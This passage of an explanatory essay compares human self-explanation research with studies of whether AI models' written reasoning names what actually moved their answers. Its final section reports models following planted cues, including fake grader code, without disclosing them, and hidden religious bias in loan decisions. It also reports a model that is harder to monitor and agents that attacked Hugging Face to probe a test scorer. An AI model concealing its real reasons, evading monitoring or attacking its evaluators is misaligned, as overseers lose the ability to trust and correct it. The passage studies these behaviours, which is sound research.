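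The researchers then told participants that the computer had altered some ratings and asked them to recall the originals. Participants recalled their exact rating for 43% of the faces where they had missed a change and 52% of those where they had caught one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They gave the altered rating only about 3% of the time. So people who failed to object to a false rating mostly hadn't forgotten their own or adopted the false one, although on average their recalled ratings moved slightly towards it.

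Some participants may have rated the faces again instead of remembering. In that case, they still felt much the same about each face, even after writing down reasons for feeling differently.

These results could mean that people often miss a switch while remembering their original choice, which would weaken the evidence from Grassi's identification test. But Sagana and colleagues counted a change as detected only if the person wrote a comment about it. If many of the others noticed and kept quiet, that would explain why they remembered their ratings almost as well as the people who commented. An experimenter could test for silent detection by switching only one choice per person and immediately asking, "Is this the one you picked?" The question might prompt some people to notice, but if many still said yes, silent detection could not be the explanation.

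Someone could remember her choice and still accept the wrong photograph, because she pointed to the one on the left and the experimenter seemed to hand her that one. People do rely on their own movements in this way. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite mistake. People confidently rejected the outcome they wanted because they had reached it through an incorrect action, which looks like self-inference.

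Explaining a choice may also affect how much people like what they chose. After their switching task, Taya and colleagues asked people to rate each face separately. People rated the chosen face above the rejected one by an average of 0.68 standard deviations when they had given no reasons, 0.91 when they had explained a real choice, and 0.38 when they had explained a switched one. Among the 25 people who rated the faces again about two weeks later, the gap was almost the same in all three cases.

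A woman who says she likes a face for its eyes may therefore come to like it more, so her stated reason may affect her later preference even if it did not cause her choice. She may also like the face more because she has looked at it for longer. People who had given reasons for a switched choice still preferred the faces they had originally picked.

These experiments are most conclusive about the switched choices. When someone sincerely gives a reason that fits only the face she rejected, the reason can't have caused her choice, and introspection can't have told her that it did. People can evidently produce such reasons quickly and without sounding unsure, as the split-brain patient P.S. did when he explained the shovel. As in his case, this doesn't show that people also make up the reasons they give for choices they did make. A woman who did choose the face in her hand may remember being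 struck by its smile. Switching the photograph removes the match between that memory and the face she sees, so it can't show how much she relies on memory when the two agree.

### Arguing people out of their reasons

Another way to test a stated reason is to persuade the person that it is mistaken and see whether she changes her mind. In 2000 the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy tried this with about 30 students, using stories written to describe acts that were offensive but harmless. In the best-known story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday in France, decide to have sex. Julie is on the pill and Mark uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, keep it secret and feel closer.

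Most of the students said this was wrong. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out. Many gave up one reason after another but kept their verdict, and some finally said they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. Haidt called this "moral dumbfounding". He argued that people usually reach moral verdicts through quick intuitions and then look for reasons, as a lawyer looks for arguments to support a client.

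Suppose a student stops believing that the siblings will suffer but condemns them as firmly as before. Her belief about harm then seems not to have caused her verdict. But this inference holds only if she really has stopped believing they will suffer.

In 2015 Edward Royzman and colleagues argued that many people who seem dumbfounded by a story about sibling incest still have reasons for condemning it. When asked about the story, many did not accept that the siblings would come to no harm. Others thought incest was wrong in itself, which the interviewer's points about contraception do not rebut. Once the researchers excluded everyone who endorsed either reason, hardly any dumbfounded people remained.

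This is a serious objection to the original interviews. A story's author can declare that nobody gets hurt, but a reader may have good grounds for doubting it. If a friend says he drives perfectly safely after six beers, I may be unable to answer his arguments and still believe that he is dangerous. A student who stops arguing with the interviewer may be in the same position, so her silence doesn't show that she has no reason left for her view.

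In 2020 Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied that people who agree with a reason on a questionnaire haven't necessarily based their verdict on it, since it may appeal to them only because someone suggested it. The researchers therefore checked whether people had also mentioned the reason themselves before anyone suggested it, and whether those who objected to the siblings' act because it might be harmful applied the same standard to other behaviour. Few people met all of these conditions, and some of the rest admitted that they had no reason for their verdict.

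McHugh's stricter standard fits the distinction between a reason someone endorses and the reason that moved her. But it may be too strict, since people can act on a reason they apply inconsistently. For example, someone may sincerely refuse to fly because it is dangerous and still ride a motorcycle.

Even if a student sincerely gives up her belief about harm, that belief may still have helped cause her verdict. She may also believe that incest is wrong in itself, which may be enough to sustain the verdict. Or she may have come to condemn incest years ago because she thought it harmful, and may still condemn it after giving up that belief.

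The interviews also count against the idea that people always invent a reason when they lack one. P.S. had an answer ready about the chicken shed, but some of Haidt's students admitted they could not explain their verdict. However, an interviewer had challenged every reason the students gave, and most people who explain a choice don't face such questioning.

An experimenter can avoid some of these problems by varying the story instead of arguing with people about it. Each person would read one version, in which the siblings run a high, moderate or low risk of harm, and then say how much risk they think there is. If people condemn the siblings less when they believe the risk is lower, then harm affects their verdicts, even if none of them would change their minds in an interview.

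## Studies that compare stated priorities with measured ones

Varying the risk of harm in a story can show whether harm affects someone's verdict. But most choices depend on several things at once, and people often claim to know which mattered most. The woman who took her flat for the quiet may say that the rent mattered too, but less. Psychologists can test such a claim by having someone make many choices between options that differ in known ways. They use the choices to estimate how much each feature mattered, then compare this with how much the person thinks it mattered.

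### Estimating weights from choices

The usual model gives each option a value, which is the sum of weight times attribute. With three attributes, this is

*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃

Each *x* is how well the option does on one attribute, here scored from 0 to 1, and each *w* is how much that attribute matters to the person choosing. Suppose Clara is choosing a flat and gives quiet a weight of 0.6, low rent 0.3 and light 0.1.

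| Flat (invented) | Quiet | Low rent | Light | Value to Clara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.54 + 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.65 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.24 + 0.27 + 0.08 = 0.59 |

Clara chooses flat A, which is 0.5 better on quiet, over flat B, which is 0.7 better on rent and has more light. Unless she dislikes light, a researcher can infer that quiet matters at least 1.4 times as much to her as rent (0.7 ÷ 0.5). In the next pair, the flats have the same light, but one is 0.4 better on quiet and the other is 0.9 better on rent. She takes the cheaper flat, so quiet matters at most 2.25 times as much as rent (0.9 ÷ 0.4). The true figure is 2, and further choices would narrow the range.

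Real people waver, so researchers usually treat each choice as a matter of probability. A common formula is

probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*β*(*V*_A − *V*_B)))

where *β* is how consistently the person follows her own weights. If Clara's *β* is 20, she will choose A about 77% of the time when it is ahead by 0.06, and almost always when it is ahead by 0.3. A computer then searches for the weights and the *β* that best explain all her choices.

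Suppose Clara says that rent mattered twice as much to her as quiet. With those two weights swapped, A would be worth 0.44 and B 0.74, so she should have taken B. If the researcher sets how quiet and cheap each flat is, the measured weights are estimates of how much changing one attribute alone would have changed her choices, which is the test for an actual cause.

### A hundred choices between homes or films

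Morris and colleagues ran five studies of this kind with 1,144 people in the United States. In three of them, 723 people in total each made 100 choices between two options with nine attributes. Two of these studies used imaginary rental homes, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, with attributes such as the quality of the plot, dialogue and cinematography, and people later had to watch the trailer for a film they had chosen. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. Afterwards, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute, from "Didn't care about it at all" to "It completely determined my choices".

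The researchers then correlated each person's nine reported weights with the nine weights estimated from their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 in the study of films. But about half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, so they could get a perfect score just by naming it. Morris and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without these people. They also checked whether people scored well only because they knew which attributes they had ignored.

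| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Using only each person's three most important attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Average error in a weight, on a scale from −1 to 1 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

People who chose homes were therefore accurate even about the attributes they used. They were less accurate about films, perhaps partly because the films were real and the researchers couldn't vary their attributes independently. A film with a clever plot probably tends to have good dialogue too, so it is hard for either the viewer or a computer to identify which one influenced the choice.

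People also varied widely in how accurately they reported their weights, from almost perfectly to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues looked for traits that might explain these differences, including reasoning ability, attention and how insightful people considered themselves, but none reliably predicted accuracy.

### How people combined the attributes

People don't always add up everything they care about. Morris and colleagues allowed for three shortcuts, which Clara could use on flats A and B:

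- She could judge by quiet alone and take A.
- She could count all three attributes equally and take B, whose scores add up to 2.1 against 1.6 for A.
- She could ignore how large each difference is, and ask only which flat is better on each attribute. A would then win on quiet, with a weight of 0.6, and B on rent and light, with a combined weight of 0.4, so she would take A.

Some of these shortcuts can be combined, which gives six possible methods including the full weighted sum. Only 40% of people seem to have used the full sum. The researchers described each shortcut and asked people whether they had used it. In the two studies of homes, 35% and 36% of people described their whole method correctly, and in the study of films 47% did. Random guessing would have been correct about 17% of the time.

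Most people therefore got at least part of their method wrong, although the computer may have misidentified some people's methods. When the researchers tested it on simulated choosers whose methods they knew, it identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them. A person who says that quiet mattered most to her is therefore more likely to be right than one who describes exactly how she traded off quiet against rent.

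### Comparing choosers with paid observers

People could have inferred their weights from their own choices. Someone who took the larger home 90 times out of 100, for example, can conclude that size mattered to her. To test whether this kind of inference was enough, Morris and colleagues recruited 421 observers and paired each with someone from the first study of homes or the study of films. Each observer saw the same pairs of options and the chooser's pick from each, then answered the same questions about the chooser's weights and method. Unlike the choosers, the observers earned a bonus for accuracy.

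The choosers were still more accurate. The observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, and the choosers' averages were higher by 0.17 and 0.25. The choosers had a smaller advantage in describing the method. They were 24–35% more likely than observers to get the whole method right, and the statistical evidence for this difference was fairly weak.

Observers did well enough on homes that self-inference could explain much of the choosers' accuracy, though the choosers may not have relied on it. The gap between choosers and observers is good evidence that choosers had some information the observers lacked. That information might have come from introspection, but a chooser might also have known from years of flat-hunting that she can't stand a small kitchen. Morris and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that such past experience explains the whole gap. People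 with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. Choosing from a table of attributes is also unlike choosing in real life, so memories of real choices may not have helped much. And observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in age, sex and other demographics.

The evidence about experience is more persuasive than the evidence about demographics. Two women of the same age and background may feel differently about kitchens, so an observer doesn't learn much of what a chooser knows about herself just by sharing her demographics.

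A chooser may also remember what she was looking at. The researchers made everyone wait seven seconds before each choice, and someone who spent that time comparing kitchens has a good clue that kitchens mattered to her. The observer saw only the table of attributes and the final choice. If observers could also watch a recording of the chooser's eye movements, they might close some of the gap. Any advantage the chooser still had would be better evidence of introspection.

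An experimenter could get closer to the answer by changing how people choose in a way those people couldn't predict, as Morris and colleagues propose. They suggest using subtle visual cues, which other researchers have found can shift choices between options like these. Researchers can go further with a language model by training it to give particular weights to different considerations.

### What decision scientists expected

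Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results of the studies of homes. On average, they predicted a correlation of 0.44 between reported and estimated weights. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by only three of them. Senior faculty predicted the lowest correlation, averaging 0.32. The experts were much better at predicting what share of people would correctly describe their own method. Their average guess was 36%, almost exactly the real figure.

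This suggests that many experts had come to underestimate how well people know their own priorities, at least in a task like this one. But 0.44 was not an unreasonable guess, since other researchers had reported correlations of about that size.

### Parents choosing schools

In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) asked 202 parents of high-school-age children to choose between three imaginary schools, 14 times. The schools differed on seven attributes, including graduation rate, average score on a college entrance test and the share of students who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. The parents then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute.

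The average correlation between stated and measured weights was 0.54. Cash and Oppenheimer also used each set of weights to calculate which school a parent would choose. The two results differed in 464 of 2,828 cases, or about 16%. In three similar experiments, which included people without children, the figure was between 18% and 21%. They concluded that people lack the self-knowledge they need to choose schools that match their priorities.

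Cash and Oppenheimer's correlation of 0.54 isn't directly comparable with Morris's 0.80. Morris and colleagues asked whether people knew which attributes mattered more in their own choices. Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and asked whether the parents who gave it more weight than other parents also said that they did. Suppose Priya's choices give graduation rates a weight of 50% and Tom's give them 54%, but Priya says 54% and Tom says 50%. Both would do well on Morris's measure, because they correctly say that graduation rates mattered most to them. But they would do badly on Cash and Oppenheimer's, because Priya's stated weight is higher than Tom's although her actual weight is lower.

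People can't do well on Cash and Oppenheimer's measure just by repeating what everyone believes. If every parent gave the stock answer that graduation rates matter most, their answers wouldn't reflect how their priorities differed. A correlation of 0.54 is therefore some evidence against Nisbett and Wilson's view that people explain themselves using theories they share with others. Parents seem to have known something about their own priorities, although they could have inferred it from the 14 choices they had just made.

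Even perfect self-knowledge wouldn't have produced a correlation of 1, because 14 choices give only a rough estimate of anyone's weights. Cash and Oppenheimer simulated parents who always followed the real parents' stated weights, and the simulated parents' average correlation was 0.77. The real parents' average was well below that. Some may not have wanted to admit how much a school's racial make-up influenced them, which would explain part of the gap.

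The 16% figure also includes some measurement error. The same researchers applied their method to choices between jobs, homes, romantic partners and colleges in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024). Real people's stated and measured weights led to different choices in 14–17% of cases, compared with 6–7% for simulated people who followed their stated weights exactly. Around two-fifths of the disagreement might therefore have arisen even if everyone had known their weights perfectly.

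Another result in that paper further supports people's reports. Cash and Oppenheimer asked 239 people to choose between homes, and then between different homes a day or two later. The weights estimated from the first choices accounted for 93% of those choices but predicted only 84% of the later ones. The weights that people had stated on the first occasion did almost as well, predicting 82% of the later choices. Much of the measured weights' apparent superiority therefore came from fitting chance features of the original choices.

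This makes it hard to treat every disagreement between the stated and measured weights as the person's mistake. It doesn't show that the stated weights were right, though, because quite different weights lead to the same choice when one home is better on nearly everything.

In one of the school experiments, people seem to have understated how much a grade influenced their choices. Cash and Oppenheimer gave some participants an overall grade for each school from a fictional ratings website. On average, the grade carried 12–17% of the weight in people's choices, depending on the version of the experiment, but people said it had carried only 6–12%. They may have been unaware of how much they relied on it, or reluctant to admit trusting a website they had never heard of.

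Part of this gap may come from how the researchers calculated the weights. For each attribute, they took the difference in estimated preference between the levels a person liked most and least, then divided it by the sum of these differences across all attributes. Random errors in the estimates will nearly always leave some difference, so even an attribute the person ignored would appear to have some weight.

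### Older studies that assumed a weighted sum

Psychologists began comparing stated and measured weights in the 1960s. In a typical study, people made a series of judgements, often more than 100, and the researcher used linear regression to estimate how much each piece of information had counted. The weights people reported often matched these estimates poorly, and people typically claimed to have used more of the information than they seemed to have.

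Researchers in this tradition usually assumed that everyone had added up all the attributes. Suppose a man rejects any flat he can't afford, then takes the quietest of the rest. He explains this accurately, but a regression gives rent and quiet fixed weights that don't describe what he did. If the researcher then asks him to divide 100 points between rent and quiet, he can't give a correct answer. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, a 2026 paper on models of judgement, describes a similar objection from Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues, who argued that people often use simpler strategies than weighing everything, and that regression leaves out the order in which people look for information and when they stop.

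Even when someone uses a weighted formula, the analysis can make her seem to lack self-knowledge. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, demonstrated this with a formula that used seven pieces of information to predict whether a university would offer an applicant a place. He analysed the formula's predictions with the same linear regression he had used on human judges, and found reliable use of only five of the seven. If a person had used this formula and correctly reported using all seven, a researcher would have concluded that she was exaggerating.

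Some researchers have asked people to recognise their own weights instead of stating them. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from a set that included other doctors' policies. They were no better at recognising the policies they had stated than those the researchers had derived statistically from their prescribing. So a doctor may fail to recognise the statistical version because she finds it hard to recognise her own policy in a list of weights, rather than because she lacks insight into her decisions.

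Researchers using better measures have sometimes found self-knowledge to be more accurate. In *Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning*, Lagnado, Newell and colleagues (2006) had people learn to predict an outcome from four cues. Using new measures of self-knowledge, they found that people had accurate knowledge of both the task and how they were making their judgements. Two of the researchers, Ben Newell and David Shanks, later wrote the sceptical review of unconscious influences on decisions.

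Morris and colleagues avoided one of the main problems in the older work by fitting several methods to each person's choices. But they still asked for 100 choices, and Cash and Oppenheimer argue that long series of choices tire people and push them towards relying on a single attribute. A participant who decides after ten pairs to take whichever home is cheaper can easily say so at the end. Her report would be grounded, because her rule produces both her choices and her explanation, but she may have adopted the rule only because the task was repetitive. Morris and colleagues reply that people who used several attributes were also accurate, and that repetition could equally have made people choose out of habit.

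### Influences missing from the table

The studies of homes, films and schools all gave people a list of what might matter. Someone choosing a real flat instead walks through it, talks to the agent and notices a smell in the hall. She may not think of some of these things as features of the flat, so she would probably find it harder to say how much each one affected her. Morris and colleagues accept that people may be less aware of an influence when it isn't set out as explicitly as in their tables.

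The priorities people use when choosing from a table of features may also differ from those they have in real life. Cash and Oppenheimer asked 220 people to choose between three pop songs based on descriptions of features such as tempo, length and how easy the song was to dance to. The participants then listened to all three songs and rated them. Excluding those whose top ratings tied, only 40% gave their highest rating to the song they had chosen, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Someone could know exactly how much weight she gave to tempo when reading the descriptions and still know little about what makes her enjoy a song.

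Morris and colleagues also didn't test whether people knew about influences that weren't in the table. They randomised the order of the two homes on the screen, so a slight preference for one side would have made a person's choices look less consistent without affecting her score for self-knowledge. They also excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80% of the time, which was a sensible way to remove people who were clicking without reading. But this might also have excluded someone who favoured one position as strongly as the invented Ruth favoured the last flat, even though Ruth sincerely believed she was choosing for quiet.

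A high correlation between stated and measured weights is therefore compatible with the experiments on hidden influences. A shopper might know precisely how she trades price against quality but not know that she favours whatever is on the right. Nisbett and Bellows's readers were similarly right about some influences and wrong about others. An experimenter could test both kinds of knowledge in the same people by adding an influence, such as a brighter background behind one of the homes, and asking them to estimate its weight as well as the weights of rent and size.

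People can also know their weights without knowing where those weights came from. Clara may correctly report that quiet mattered twice as much to her as rent, but not realise that this is because she grew up beside a motorway, or because she slept badly last night. If she thinks the motorway was the cause when it was really the bad night, she is wrong about why she values quiet but still right that she chose the flat because it was quiet.

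## Whether an AI system's written reasoning names what moved its answer

The causes of a language model's answer are easier to find than those of a person's, because a researcher can ask the model the same question twice with one sentence changed, and the model keeps no memory of the first attempt. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can check whether that reasoning mentions the cause.

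A language model produces text one piece at a time, usually a word or part of a word. To choose each piece, it runs all the text so far through a limited series of calculations. It then adds the piece to the text and starts again, so it can use what it has already written. Writing out steps therefore lets it carry out calculations that are too long to finish while choosing a single piece. For example, a model that has to multiply 17 by 24 can write "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68", and then only has to add two numbers.

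The same lines also read as an explanation. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), from the Canadian AI institute Amii, compares them to what a tutor might say to a student. Many researchers treat them as explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 16 of 42 medical AI papers presented written reasoning as a way of interpreting a model. But a line can look like a step in an argument and have no effect on the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a question to an answer. The question can shape the reasoning, which then shapes the answer, or it can affect the answer directly. If only the direct route matters, the reasoning merely justifies an answer the model would have given anyway. Both routes can also operate at once, much as noise and viewing order both affected the woman's choice of flats.

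### Planting a cue

Written reasoning is faithful if it names the factors that moved the answer. To test this, a researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a cue that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)." If the model switches to A, the cue probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the reasoning mentions it. Nisbett and Wilson exposed people to influences in much the same way, but could usually compare only group averages.

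Models still fail this test in 2026. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post about an experiment at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that thirty models from several companies all sometimes followed a cue to a wrong answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were among those that did so most often, and their reasoning rarely credited the cue. However, OpenAI releases only a summary of these models' reasoning, so the full text may have mentioned the cue more often.

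Turpin and colleagues published the first clear result of this kind in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they compared similar questions that differed in some biasing feature, and found that the feature affected the models' answers but the written reasoning didn't mention it. So the reasoning left out a cause, but it could still have affected the answers if the feature changed which arguments the models wrote down.

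In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six cues on four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and two of Anthropic's Claude models, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The cues were:

- a user's opinion about the answer
- an earlier answer that the researchers had scripted for the model
- a black square beside the correct option in ten worked examples
- an answer in the question's metadata
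- computer code that seemed to come from the grader
- a message that gave the answer and said the model had gained unauthorised access to it

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) summarises the result as showing that reasoning models disclose their reliance on such cues less than 20% of the time.

Anthropic later stated that its newer models used these cues so little that the test no longer worked. The Redwood experiment suggests that Anthropic overstated this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never adopted a user's wrong opinion, but it followed the black square to a wrong answer on 24% of eligible questions. The supposed grading code influenced it much more.

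All thirty models were less likely to credit a cue that pointed to the right answer than one that pointed to a wrong answer. The median gap was about 34 percentage points, but some of this gap comes from how researchers correct for chance. Suppose researchers add a cue to a set of four-option questions, and a model switches to the cued option on 150 questions and to each of the other two options on 30. About 30 of the 150 switches would have happened without the cue, so the cue caused about 120. If the reasoning credits the cue in 60 cases, the corrected rate is 50% (60 ÷ 120). But when the cued option is correct, a model may also switch to it because it solves the problem on a second attempt. The correction then removes too few switches, and the model looks less faithful than it is. When the Redwood researchers dropped every question that a model could sometimes solve without the cue, the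 gap fell to 19 points.

The remaining gap may exist because a model can usually argue well for a right answer without mentioning the cue. When the cue points to a wrong answer, the model's own argument tends to lead to a different one, so the text is more likely to include something that explains the switch to the cued answer.

### Disagreements about a single answer

One of the post's examples shows how hard these texts can be to score. DeepSeek-R1 had to choose the best next step for an 87-year-old woman who was refusing insulin and understood that she would die without it. The planted grading code marked (B), asking a court to appoint a guardian, as correct. R1's reasoning repeatedly favored (C), offering insulin but letting her refuse it. At one point it included "since the internal function says 'B', I'll go with that", then it returned to (C). The final answer was (B), and the accompanying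 explanation cited the woman's isolation and the need for an independent assessment but didn't mention the code.

The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether reasoning was faithful. It rated this example faithful because the reasoning mentioned the code and the answer seemed to depend on it. An older judge, Claude 3 Opus, rated it unfaithful because the reasoning also included an argument against relying on the code. Across the same transcripts, Claude 3 Opus rated R1 much less faithful than Opus 4.8 did, with figures close to those of Chen and colleagues. A low disclosure rate can therefore partly reflect a strict judge.

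The insulin example also shows that the reasoning and the final explanation can name different causes. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a cue had influenced openly available models. The reasoning mentioned the cue but the final answer did not in 55.4% of cases, both mentioned it in 32.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. The reasoning therefore mentioned the cue about 88% of the time, far more often than the figure from Chen and colleagues would suggest. But this study searched for keywords, and a text can mention a professor's opinion without saying that it influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that disclosure also depends on the kind of cue. Models from every developer it tested disclosed social pressure less often than cues that involved breaking a rule.

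### Planting a reason in the reasoning

Researchers can also plant a cause in the written reasoning itself. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, ran this test on three models with 50 different lists. One list was the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, in which the models almost always included Albert Einstein. The researchers inserted a sentence at the start of the reasoning, as if the model had written it, giving a reason to leave him out. The mild version said that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name, and the hostile version expressed hatred of humans. They then asked the models why Einstein was missing.

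| Model | Item still listed (hostile reason) | Item still listed (mild reason) | Reason disclosed (hostile) | Reason disclosed (mild) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 44% | 5% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% | 7% | 18% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 14% | 1% | 14% |

The planted sentence changed most of the lists, so written reasoning can be an actual cause of an answer. Yet the models' later explanations often gave unrelated reasons, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. These explanations resemble the split-brain patient's remark about the chicken shed, but the models weren't simply cut off from the cause. Qwen3-235B disclosed the mild reason four times as often as the hostile one, which suggests that training against offensive statements affects which causes a model discloses. Hao and colleagues also found strong internal activity of a kind associated with flattery and deception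 while the models gave these explanations. If that activity indicates deception, the explanations aren't confabulations, but the same activity might also appear in honest text about an awkward subject.

The disclosure rates for mild reasons may be too low because the researchers report asking the follow-up question after every response with a planted reason, including those that still listed the item. DeepSeek-R1 omitted the item in only 56% of the mild cases, so its disclosure rate of 35.3% could be as high as 63% in the cases where the reason worked (35.3 ÷ 56.4). The same adjustment raises its rate for hostile reasons only from 5% to 7%.

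### Causes that need no steps

Models' written reasoning also leaves out influences that nobody planted to mislead them. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on decisions about job, loan and university applications. Other AI models suggested features that might matter, and the researchers made pairs of applications that differed in one feature. They looked for features that changed decisions but were cited by the model in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision flipped.

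In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 evaluated two versions of each of 2,500 loan applications, with a different sentence about religion in each version. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. For one pair with identical finances, its stated reason for the rejection was that the applicant's debts were too large for his income, and its stated reason for the approval was that his good credit outweighed the same debts.

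The debts may still have been a cause of the rejection, since the model might have approved both versions if the debts had been smaller. Religion may have affected how heavily the debts counted, in which case the stated reason was correct but incomplete. Some decisions may have flipped because of incidental wording, and in those cases the model was right not to cite religion. The average shift of 3.7 points is therefore better evidence of an omitted cause than any single pair.

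A name or a sentence about religion can influence a model without the model writing anything down, because it can directly affect each word the model chooses, with no intermediate result to store. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore argue that written reasoning can be necessary for a task and still omit some of the information behind the answer. Unfaithful reasoning also occurs on ordinary questions, although *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found it in a relatively low percentage of responses.

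### When the answer needs the steps

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, thinks tests with easy cues make written reasoning look less informative than it is. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) compares the written reasoning to a scratchpad. A model can use a cue such as "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect the cue in the text. If using the cue takes several steps, the model has to write them down, and a reader can see them.

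METR chose maths problems that a model had got wrong in all ten attempts and added a clue to the answer, so a correct answer almost certainly meant the model had used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from easy to complicated. One gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of Latin. METR also measured how likely each model was to work out the clue without writing any steps, and found that the clues it had copied from Anthropic's tests required no written steps.

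Among 21,272 responses that used clues requiring written steps, researchers found only three in which the reasoning plausibly failed both to show the steps and to mention the clue. This is strong evidence that models rarely hide steps they need. However, the researchers had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to rely on the clues, and they acknowledge that the prompt could have made the models mention the clues more often.

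Written reasoning can also show the steps of a calculation without naming what caused the answer. METR imagines a model that is given the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". Its reasoning describes a dream about multiplying 8 by 2, later adds 7, and arrives at 23. METR counts this as faithful in a relaxed sense because the reasoning includes the whole calculation, even though it gives a false source for the numbers. Under a stricter standard that required the reasoning to acknowledge the clue, the models tested were not reliably faithful, even with complicated clues.

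A reader may be able to tell that a model used a clue even if its reasoning doesn't say so. METR gave another AI model the problem and the reasoning but not the clue. That model detected 99.3% of the responses that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It did almost as well when using the clue required no steps. But an answer to a very hard maths problem looks suspicious without a derivation, while the reasoning for rejecting a loan can look normal even if it omits that the applicant's religion affected the decision.

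Other experiments support the idea that written steps matter more on harder tasks. Jia and Mu took correct solutions by the small model Gemma-2-9B, altered one step in each, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. When they changed a number or an operation in school maths problems, the error led to a wrong answer only 4% of the time. On harder arithmetic, changing a number did so 65% of the time. In the school problems, the model usually continued to the right answer without commenting on the altered step. It may have ignored the step or corrected it, so these results don't rule out that it used its text.

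Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained a program to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. On questions that mostly tested recall, the program could often predict the answer near the start of the reasoning, long before an AI reader could predict it from the text. As DeepSeek-R1 worked through graduate-level science questions, the program and the reader improved at almost the same rate. For another model, GPT-OSS, a clear gap between the two remained even on these hard questions. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often settle on an answer in a single step, and that the text after that step doesn't change the answer's probability.

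Predicting a model's answer before it writes its reasoning doesn't show that the stated reasons are false, just as an early readiness potential didn't show that Libet's students were wrong about why they moved. A model might reach an answer for a good reason and write that reason down later, but the later text can't have determined the answer.

The reply that models need written steps for hard tasks also depends on which tasks are hard for a particular model. Boppana and colleagues found that the largest model in the DeepSeek-R1 family settled on answers earlier than the smaller ones did on the same questions. As models improve, they may therefore need written steps for fewer tasks.

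### Inferring motives from the text in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, published with the model on 3 September, states that the model's "monitorability has decreased" compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's fuller explanation, that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour. OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning. OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It also says that it saw no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor.

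If OpenAI is right, the absence of a bad motive from Astra's written reasoning is weaker evidence that Astra had no such motive than it was for earlier models. Fortune (2026) reported a further concern about Astra's "looped" design, which lets a model repeat its internal calculations before it produces more text. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about that of later models, which might extend the technique until their reasoning was completely opaque. METR's argument about hard tasks would then no longer apply, because a model could do long calculations without writing them down.

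Investigators nevertheless relied on written reasoning after an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools, when hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and full reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had shared. They concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

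There was other evidence besides the agents' stated goals. Many agents had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. They also had a way to produce what they took to be the right answers, but believed the scorer would reject answers they had obtained improperly. More answers would have been of little use to these agents, but information about the scorer might have helped. The agents also became less active in the attack when it failed to produce that information, though this is weaker evidence because many of them had stopped running by then.

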